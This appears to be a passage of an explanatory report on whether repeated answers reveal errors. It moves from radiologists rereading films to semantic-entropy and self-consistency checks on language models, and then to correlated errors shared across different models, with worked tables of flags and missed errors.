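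Swensson estimated the three parts of the variance in two ways. Working backwards from the gains in accuracy gave 43% shared, 10% reader-specific and 48% random (the total is 101% because of rounding). Using the correlations between single ratings gave 47%, 14% and 39%. The second method works because two readings of a film by the same radiologist have both the shared part (*C*) and the reader-specific part (*R*) in common, while readings by two radiologists have only *C* in common.

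Round figures between the two estimates (45% shared, 12% reader-specific and 43% random) illustrate the formula. If one radiologist reads six times, the remaining variance is 45 + 12 + 43/6, or about 64% of the original. The square root of 100/64 is about 1.25, a gain of 25%. The table applies the same calculation to other arrangements.

| Ratings averaged | Variance left | Calculated gain | Gain Swensson measured |
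|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, two readings | 78.5% | 13% | |
| Two readers, one reading each | 72.5% | 17% | |
| One reader, six readings | 64.2% | 25% | 25% |
| One reader, unlimited readings | 57.0% | 32% | |
| Six readers, one reading each | 54.2% | 36% | 34% |
| Six readers, six readings each | 48.2% | 44% | 48% |

By this calculation, a single rereading gives about three quarters of the benefit of a second radiologist. But however many times the same radiologist rereads, the gain cannot exceed 32%, because 57% of the variance remains even after rereading has removed all the random error. Six different radiologists reading once each produce a larger gain than that.

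The close match in the table is weaker support for the model than it looks, because one of the two sets of shares came from the measured gains. The shares from the correlations are a fairer test. They predict gains of about 22%, 34% and 41%. The prediction is right for six readers but too low for the other two arrangements, especially all 36 ratings.

The shares also depend on the analysis. In *Gains in accuracy from averaging ratings of abnormality*, Swensson, Gur and colleagues (1999) reported an earlier analysis, with the same design, of six radiologists' ratings of 529 films. They estimated the random part at 51%, the reader-specific part at 14% and the shared part at only 35%, and the gains at 30%, 39% and 58%. Across the three sets of estimates, the ceiling for one reader ranges from about 28% to 43%, and a single rereading gives roughly 70–80% of the gain from a second reader.

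A second reading by the same source can help considerably when much of that source's error is random. In these data, random error made up 40% to 50% of the variance. If it were only 10%, a second reading would improve accuracy by less than 3%, and unlimited rereading would improve it by about 5%. The random share for a language model has to be measured by testing language models, since it can't be inferred from radiologists.

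### From averages to conflicts

Averaging two numerical scores settles a difference without anyone having to judge it. If a radiologist rates a film 20 out of 100 on one day and 70 on another, the average is 45, which the clinic can compare with its threshold. But if the radiologist answers "yes" one day and "no" the other, somebody has to decide between the two answers.

The same model can give a rough idea of what a disagreement flag would catch. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 films, 100 of them abnormal, and on a single reading misses 20 abnormal films and wrongly marks 90 normal ones. Suppose also that the shares of 45%, 12% and 43% hold for both abnormal and normal films, and that a second radiologist would be just as accurate and cautious. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

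| Number of films | One reading | One reader, two readings | Two readers, one reading each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, missed every time | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Abnormal, readings conflict | | 21 | 24 |
| Normal, readings conflict | | 114 | 127 |
| Normal, marked at least once | 90 | 147 | 154 |

A radiologist who rereads the films catches about 10 of the 20 abnormal ones they missed the first time, and a second radiologist catches about 12. If all errors were independent, a second reading would miss only 4 of the 20. Rereading therefore finds nearly as many misses as a colleague would, but the radiologist still misses about 10 abnormal films both times, and on those the two readings show no disagreement.

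Most of the conflicts are over normal films, as in breast screening. If the clinic acted on every film marked at least once, it would find ten more abnormal films but also raise 57 more false alarms.

Real pairs of radiologists probably disagree more often than the table suggests. Garland's readers differed from themselves about two thirds as often as they differed from one another, whereas the calculated figures for one reader and two readers are much closer. One likely reason is that the calculation gives both readers the same threshold, while in the veterans' study one reader marked twice as many people as another. Many of the disagreements between those two would arise only because one was more cautious, so they would not help to decide whether a particular film is abnormal.

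### Remembering the first answer

All these calculations assume that the random errors in the two readings are unrelated. But a radiologist who remembers a film may simply repeat the earlier verdict. The Coal Board's doctors often remembered doubtful films, which are the ones on which a fresh opinion would be most useful.

Much of the gain can be lost if the radiologist remembers the first reading. If the random errors in the two readings had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the random part from 43% to about 32% of the original variance, instead of to 21.5%. The second reading would then improve accuracy by about 6% rather than 13%. With a correlation of 1, there would be no improvement. In Swensson's data, an error that a radiologist carried over from one reading to all the others would have counted as reader-specific. The reader-specific part was small, so memory probably had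 little effect on the gain there, perhaps because each radiologist had 529 films to remember.

Psychologists have found the same obstacle outside medicine. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then, without warning, asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess. A second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much, presumably because people had partly forgotten their first answer and the reasoning behind it.

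Even after three weeks, a person's second guess helped much less, compared with a guess from someone else, than a radiologist's second reading of the chest films did compared with a reading by a colleague. An important difference between the tasks is that the radiologists could examine the film afresh each time. Someone guessing the number of airports has only their own knowledge, and a gap or false belief will usually still be there three weeks later.

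In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig tried to make a person's second guess more independent of the first without a delay between the two. They had people estimate the dates of historical events. Some participants then estimated again. Others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new one. Averaging the two estimates helped more in the second group, but averaging with another person's estimate helped more still.

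## How well does disagreement among one model's answers reveal its errors?

Researchers have tested repeated answers from language models mainly as a warning sign of error. They measure how much the answers differ, rather than averaging them, and treat a large difference as a reason to doubt the answer the user sees. The warning is useful if a model's wrong answers vary more from sample to sample than its right ones do.

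A typical system works in four steps:

1. It puts the same question to the model several times, often 10 or 15, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. It sorts the samples into groups that mean the same thing.
3. It measures how widely the samples spread over those groups.
4. It shows a disagreement flag, or withholds the answer, if the spread exceeds a threshold.

The answer being checked often comes from a separate run at a low temperature. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and judged whether it was correct, then drew ten more at a temperature of 1 to measure how much they varied. A flag therefore means that the question produced conflicting answers, though the answer shown to the user may still be right.

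### Measuring the spread

A common measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on a large scale. If *p* is the share of the samples that falls into one group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Σ adds the terms for all groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. If every sample means the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

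Suppose a model gives ten answers about a dose: six recommend 500 mg, three 650 mg and one 1,000 mg. The entropy of these answers, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33, an even split between two doses gives 0.69, and ten different doses give 2.30.

This version counts every sample equally. A fuller version weights each sample by the probability the model assigned to its wording, but the makers of commercial models do not always release these probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well.

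### Deciding whether two answers agree

Free-text answers are harder to compare than the fixed categories of a screening programme, because two answers can mean different things in similar words or the same thing in different words.

Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. "Wait at least six hours" implies "wait at least four hours", but not the reverse, so the two would go into separate groups. A language model judges whether one answer implies another. It needs the question as well as the answers, because a one-word answer such as "Paris" implies nothing on its own.

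A technically correct grouping can still raise a false alarm. In one of their examples, the model Llama 2 gave the launch date of a British broadcaster's digital service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". Both were right, but only the longer answer implies the other, so the software put them in separate groups and marked the answer as unreliable.

The grouping of answers by meaning is often wrong as well. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), three specialists checked the groups for 105 medical questions. For just 30% of the questions, every group had a distinct meaning and contained only answers with that meaning.

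Comparing the answers can also cost more than producing them. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) drew 15 short answers per question from GPT-4o and tested every pair in both directions, which takes 210 checks. They estimated the cost at $0.72 per question, including about $0.61 for the checks.

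#### Splitting long answers into claims

Two long replies can agree on some claims and conflict on others. They can also cover different topics without conflicting. For example, a model that writes a person's biography twice may describe the family in one version and the career in the other.

Farquhar and colleagues checked long answers one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They computed the entropy of the new answers and the original claim together for each question, then averaged it over the questions. This average identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

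*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) used a more direct method, comparing a claim with 25 complete answers to the same prompt. Each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and entropy measures the spread of answers across these three categories. A true but minor detail can look doubtful merely because some answers omit it.

### Tests on general questions

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed checking a model's factual claims by comparing repeated samples of its answers. Outsiders can use the method because it doesn't need the model's internal probabilities or a database of correct answers. It assumes that a fact the model has learned well will recur across samples, while an invented one will change. Different versions compare the answers by shared words, by similarity of meaning or by an estimate of whether one contradicts another.

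Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six openly available models and five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics problems. They used 400 questions from each set and sampled ten answers to each question. The average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.79. This means a random wrong answer had a 79% chance of having higher entropy than a random right one, compared with 50% for guessing. Without grouping answers by meaning, the AUROC was only 0.69.

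The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. It can't catch self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors.

Results since then have varied widely. *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.58 for checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT, not far above guessing. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other signals, including how stable the answer was when the question was reworded, reached 0.82. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), the version of semantic entropy that counts samples equally ranged from 0.53 on school mathematics problems to 0.76 on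 trivia for one model.

Grouping answers by meaning is not always worth the effort. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, with 200 trivia questions each. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached 0.69 on one model and 0.89 on the other, while a simple count of overlapping words reached 0.84 and 0.87. Trivia answers are short, so two that share their words usually agree. But word overlap would be a poor way to compare two paragraphs that differ only in a dose.

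### Tests on medical questions

Penny-Dimri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on more than 1,600 questions from the British specialist examinations in obstetrics and gynaecology. The questions came from a private collection, so GPT-4o had probably not been trained on them. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and sampled ten answers to each. GPT-4o was right about half the time. Semantic entropy separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's wording is under the model.

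The method worked better on short answers. The AUROC was 0.88 for answers under 15 characters, though this estimate is imprecise, and 0.73 for those over 60. GPT-4o was also right more often when its answers were short (88%, compared with 36%).

Among the 105 questions that specialists graded, answers were right 90% of the time when all ten samples formed one group and 11% of the time when they formed two. The published AUROC of 0.97 for this subset is questionable. When all samples mean the same thing, it should hardly matter which one the specialists grade, yet they marked only 57% as right when the researchers picked the sample with the lowest perplexity. Either the groups contained different meanings or the grading was inconsistent.

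#### Repeated answers on radiology cases

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of comparing texts by using multiple-choice questions. They gave four models 94 teaching cases from a Korean ultrasound society, each with up to five images and five possible diagnoses, and asked for each diagnosis 20 times. The AUROC in the table shows how well the share of samples that gave the most common answer separated right answers from wrong ones.

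| Model | Most common answer right | AUROC of agreement | Time for one answer | Time for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.79 | 55 seconds | 9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.74 | 71 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.67 | 29 seconds | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.58 | 6 seconds | 1 minute |

Agreement was a better guide for the more accurate models, and for GPT-4o the result was statistically compatible with guessing. The estimates are rough because there were only 94 cases, and the range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 0.68 to 0.90. Han and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC to 0.83 by combining the number of votes with the model's stated confidence, but they designed and tested that score on the same cases. The times are totals for answers generated one after another, and running them in parallel would be much faster.

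A model may also give consistent judgements that other readers would dispute. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1 in BI-RADS Category 4* had each of three models read mammogram reports three times and grade how suspicious the findings were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each model's agreement across its own readings was 0.73 to 0.85. Agreement between different readers, human or machine, was only 0.09 to 0.40. A user who asked one of these models again would seldom see a conflict, even though another reader might well have chosen a different grade.

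### Errors and false alarms per 1,000 answers

The number of flags a user would see depends on the threshold, so an AUROC does not show it. Wienholt and colleagues report enough detail to calculate it. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about 706 medical images. For 500 images from a public test set, the questions were about the type of scan, the viewing plane, the organ or the abnormality. For the other 206, which came from routine hospital examinations, the models had to give a diagnosis. A medical student graded the answers, and two senior radiologists decided the uncertain cases.

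The table gives the results as counts per 1,000 answers. The counts are based on the separate accuracies for the two sets of images, because some of the paper's combined figures don't match them.

| Model and entropy threshold | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged | Correct answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 371 | 112 | 156 | 361 |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 242 | 241 | 51 | 466 |
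| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 228 | 224 | 65 | 483 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 101 | 351 | 13 | 535 |

At the lower threshold, the system would flag 527 of GPT-4o's 1,000 answers, and 70% of those would be wrong. Of the unflagged answers, 24% would be wrong. GPT-4.1 made slightly fewer errors, but its samples varied less, so the same threshold would flag only half of those errors. Of its unflagged answers, 32% would be wrong, so the absence of a flag would be less reassuring than with GPT-4o.

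In Norwegian breast screening, only about 2% of discordant readings led to a cancer diagnosis. The flags here look far more informative mainly because GPT-4o got nearly half the questions wrong. The lower threshold flagged 77% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. If a model with the same two rates made only 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the system would flag 38 errors and 286 correct answers, so about one flag in eight would mark a mistake. That share might be higher in practice, since a more accurate model's repeated answers would probably disagree less often on questions it gets right.

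Results also differed greatly by type of question. GPT-4o got 108 of the 125 questions about abnormalities wrong, and the lower threshold flagged 101 of those errors, along with 13 of the 17 correct answers. On questions about scan type, plane and organ, it flagged only 40 of 97 errors, and 41 of 278 correct answers. Much of the apparent success therefore came from flagging nearly every question about abnormalities, which GPT-4o usually got wrong. GPT-4.1's unflagged answers about abnormalities were correct 10% of the time, compared with 13% for all its answers about abnormalities.

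#### What the thresholds let through

Wienholt and colleagues set their thresholds at 0.6 and 0.3, about half and a quarter of the highest possible entropy for 15 samples. They used base-10 logarithms, which give entropies about 2.3 times smaller than natural logarithms would. On that scale, the dose example, with its split of six, three and one, has an entropy of 0.39, so only the 0.3 threshold would flag it.

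Neither threshold suits a yes-or-no question such as whether to take another dose of Tylenol. If nine of 15 samples answered yes and six answered no, the entropy would be 0.29, which is below both thresholds, so the answer would not be flagged. Only an eight-to-seven split would exceed 0.3. A yes-or-no question could never exceed 0.6, because that requires at least five different meanings among 15 samples. Han and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the entropy by its maximum for the number of answer choices.

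### Disagreement without an error

Differences in wording are the most obvious harmless cause of disagreement, and some measures of consistency do not filter them out. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* compared the consistency of GPT-4's answers on US medical licensing examination cases it diagnosed correctly with their consistency on cases it diagnosed incorrectly. One of the paper's scores measures token-level consistency, so it can fall when only the phrasing changes. That score did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses for four of the five prompt styles.

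A question may also have several acceptable answers. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested models on four hospital cases about which doctors disagree. When the researchers gave a model the same case five times, it changed its recommendation up to 40% of the time. These cases have no reference answer, so the changes can't be counted as errors. A flag would still correctly show the user that the decision is close, but a lay user could easily think the chatbot had malfunctioned.

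Agreement among a model's answers tends to be less useful for judging treatments than diagnoses, perhaps partly because a patient usually has one correct diagnosis but may have more than one reasonable treatment. With GPT-4 and 15 samples for each open-ended patient case, the best consistency measures reached an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnoses and 0.71 for treatments. The gap was similar with GPT-3.5 but reversed with Llama 3.

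How well disagreement reveals errors also depends on the form of the question. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* reports that four models repeated their answers on 93–95% of single-choice questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, but on only 72–84% of multiple-choice questions, which can have more than one right option. An answer that lists three options can change in more ways than an answer that names one, and it may still be mostly right after it changes.

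Ambiguous questions cause a different kind of disagreement. The Tylenol question leaves out the current time, so one answer may be based on a time of noon and another on ten in the morning, and each may be right for its assumed time. Asking the user for the missing fact would help more than warning that the answers conflict.

Small random differences can change an answer when a case lies close to a cut-off. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 43 video clips repeatedly in eight set-ups. Between 16% and 37% of the clips received different labels on different runs, and the changes were concentrated near the boundary between the two labels.

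### Temperature, number of samples and rephrasing

Some of the extra disagreement at a higher temperature helps reveal errors. When Penny-Dimri and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, but the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76 for the fuller version of semantic entropy and from 0.67 to 0.75 for the version that only counts samples. At the low temperature, the model repeated its most common answer so often that ten samples showed little of the alternatives.

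Users can't always choose the temperature. The study by Han and colleagues included three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and none allowed the temperature to be changed. Even at a temperature of zero, such a model would not be fully consistent, because it may still draw its intermediate reasoning at random. The autism study sent Gemini 2.5 Pro an identical request five times at a temperature of zero, and accuracy differed by 7 percentage points between the best and worst runs. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) points out that hidden settings and sudden version updates may also affect answers on consumer websites.

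The effect of more samples depends on the rule for flagging. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and a different one 10% of the time. If any difference triggers a flag, two samples will trigger it 18% of the time, five samples 41% and ten samples 65%, even though the model is equally reliable in each case. But a user who asks only twice can miss disagreement. If the shares in the dose example were the model's true probabilities, two answers would name the same dose 46% of the time, and the user would see no sign of conflict.

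Small samples also make a model look more consistent than it is. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, proved that the measured share of the most common answer is too high on average when the same samples are used both to select that answer and to measure its share. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, the leading one will average about 69% of five samples and 62% of ten, although its true share is 50%. They correct for this by picking the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. In their tests on five commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the correction was largest on hard questions, where the leading answers were close.

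The benefit of extra samples levels off. For Gemini 3 Pro, Han and colleagues found that the correlation between agreement and accuracy rose from 0.35 with five samples to about 0.5 with 15. They judged that about ten samples were enough across the models.

Rephrasing the question can expose an answer that depends on irrelevant wording, but Wienholt and colleagues warn that rephrasing may change the clinical meaning, in which case a different answer might be correct. Stable answers can also mislead. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) asked five versions of medical image models about chest X-rays, using several equivalent wordings. The models whose answers changed least were the most likely to give the same answer after the researchers removed the X-ray, so their answers were consistent largely because they did not depend on the image.

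## Which errors does a model repeat, and does a different model catch them?

Tan and colleagues measured how common self-consistent errors are, which repeated sampling cannot expose. They took a model's answer at a temperature of zero and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original, and as inconsistent if any differed in meaning.

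They did this for nine models, five versions of Alibaba's Qwen and four of Meta's Llama, on two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

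On four mid-sized models, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54. It can fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, because some right answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than an error that never changes.

That result is partly circular, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their consistency. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on them, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

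Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the number of samples and the temperature. A wrong answer that the model gives with 95% probability would appear in all 15 samples 46% of the time, so some of the errors counted as self-consistent would lose that label with more samples or a higher temperature.

### What more samples can and cannot do

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of them. On another 100, it is right half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. It always gets the remaining 850 right. A user who asks each question once receives about 100 wrong answers, 50 from the first group and about 50 from the second.

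If any difference between samples triggers a disagreement flag, the results are as follows.

| Samples per question | Questions flagged | Questions with a unanimous wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 5 | 94 | 53 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |

With *n* samples, the number of unanimous wrong answers is 50 + 100 × 0.5ⁿ. Extra samples shrink the second term towards zero, but the total never falls below 50.

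If errors were independent and the model had a 10% chance of giving the same wrong answer on each try at any question, it would still make about 100 errors per 1,000 answers. But all five samples would be wrong on only one question in 100,000.

In the original example, five samples leave 906 questions unflagged, and about 6% of those answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all single answers. This is a much smaller improvement than a user might expect from five agreeing answers. Repeated sampling helps even less if the model improves in the way Tan and colleagues observed. A better version whose answers vary on only 20 questions instead of 100 would make 60 errors per 1,000 answers, and repeated sampling could never reveal 50 of them.

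### Tests on stronger models

The models in that study were small by commercial standards. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students asked each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

The largest version, gpt-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the results, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent, but the two were about equally accurate overall.

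Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of three Claude models from Anthropic, using 48 questions and ten samples per question. The largest model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such high-agreement answers were wrong. These percentages are rough because the test was small. GPQA is also deliberately hard, and some of its official answers may be mistaken, so error rates should be lower on everyday questions.

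*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence from medicine. It tested models on clinical situations where clinicians had confirmed serious mistakes, presenting each situation in superficially different forms. After adjustment for medical knowledge, the more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat the mistakes. This relationship appeared when comparing models but not when comparing topics within one model, so it may help a developer choose a model but doesn't help a user identify which answers to distrust.

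Repeated sampling can still be the best warning available. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an Apple model that runs on the user's device. A classifier that used only what the user can see, such as an answer's length and style, did no better than chance at distinguishing confident errors from right answers. Comparing five samples beat the best signal from a single answer by 0.19 in AUROC on trivia and 0.11 on school mathematics.

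### Why a model repeats an error

Tan and colleagues suspect that models repeat errors because of common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training, but they did not test either cause. Nobody has yet established how much each contributes.

A misconception can become the most probable answer if enough of the training text repeats it. Wrong answers that many models share are evidence of this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive option.

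Outdated knowledge should have the same effect. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a medicine after a developer has collected the training data, the model will probably repeat the old dose in every sample, because it learned that dose from many reliable documents. When the model never learned a fact, its guesses are more likely to vary, which sampling can reveal, unless it has a habitual guess.

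One such habit is favouring or avoiding particular option letters on multiple-choice tests. Ding found that gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, although D was correct in a quarter of cases. After the options were reordered, gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content on just 35% of questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) warns that a preference for a letter can look like knowledge. A model that favours A will appear to understand the questions whose correct answer is A.

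The error may also be in the question. Suppose a user asks, "Since Tylenol and paracetamol are different drugs, can I take a full dose of each?" They are the same drug. A model that accepts the premise may approve a double dose in every sample, because every sample starts from the same false statement. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites research in which models endorsed unsafe medical premises instead of correcting them.

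Finally, developers often train models on human ratings of their replies, and Ding suggests that this may concentrate probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested a related explanation on two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Comparing each model's answers with and without reasoning kept training and size constant. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match.

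Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 38% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user of a reasoning model should therefore get fewer wrong answers, but asking again is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

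### Does another model make the same mistakes?

An error that one model always repeats may be specific to that model. If so, a second model can expose it, much as a second radiologist offsets the first one's peculiarities.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. At that rate, a second model would repeat the error on about five of the 50 stubborn questions in the example. Llama was five times larger than Qwen, however, and other pairs of models may share more errors.

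Other studies also found that a second model helps most when the first model's answers agree with each other. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, drew two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one. When a model's own answers agreed, its wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than its right ones did. Disagreement between models was less informative when the model's own answers already varied. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) likewise found that single models often produced wrong programs that all behaved alike, and that mixing models reduced this problem.

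The second model can check the first model's answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used the second model to calculate how improbable the wording of the first model's answer was. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, this detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty about its words. Semantic entropy scored higher but required much more computation.

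#### Why some studies report much more overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the 9.6% figure. The paper compares 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 on another, run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

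Kim and colleagues and Tan and colleagues divide by different totals. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong, model B also gets 20 of those wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 12. Kim and colleagues would measure the overlap as 12 out of 20, or 60%. But B repeats only 12 of A's 100 errors, so comparing their answers would expose the other 88. Tan and colleagues also start from one model's errors, but their measure is stricter because both models must repeat the error in every sample.

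The question format also affects how often two models give the same wrong answer. When both err on a four-option question, they often match by chance because there are only three wrong answers. Chance matches are less likely on an open question about a dose, which has many possible wrong answers.

In Ding's figures for 46 GPQA questions, two models from different companies, gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on ten. Sonnet 4.6 shared ten wrong answers with gpt-4.1, and Opus 4.7 shared six. If gpt-4.1 got about 24 of the questions wrong, as its overall accuracy suggests, the Claude models repeated between a quarter and two fifths of its errors. That is well above 9.6%, though these questions were harder and offered only four options.

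#### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If both are right on 80% of four-option questions, they will both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79%, the similarity score is about 0.39. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 is the maximum. The published measure also accounts for the probabilities each model assigns to the options.

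Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found this, even after adjusting for shared developers. So as models improve, a second model will probably make fewer errors, but its errors are more likely to match the first model's.

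#### How much correlation reduces the benefit

Some newer studies ask only whether two models fail on the same questions, whatever their wrong answers are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is:

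effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

The panel of nine models (*k* = 9) was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their votes had been independent. People had disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of these "errors" are matters of opinion. But even on the 179 clearest pairs, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

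Correlation matters less to a user who compares just two models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both err, where *p* and *q* are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation:

both wrong = *p* × *q* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

In the 1,000-question example, the first model was wrong on 10% of questions. Suppose a second model is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the first model's, as Kohli found. Both will be wrong on about 45 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as on Helm, about 27 errors will pass without a flag. These figures come from different tasks, so the table is only an illustration.

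| What the user compares with the first answer | Wrong answers with no flag | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One more sample from the same model | 75 | 50 |
| Four more samples from the same model | 53 | 94 |
| One answer from a different model, correlation 0.39 | 27 | 128 |
| One answer from a different model, independent errors | 6 | 184 |

Under these assumptions, one answer from another model exposes more errors than any number of repeated answers from the first model, even though the models' errors are clearly correlated. It also produces more flags, and the first model was right in 55 of the 128 flagged cases.

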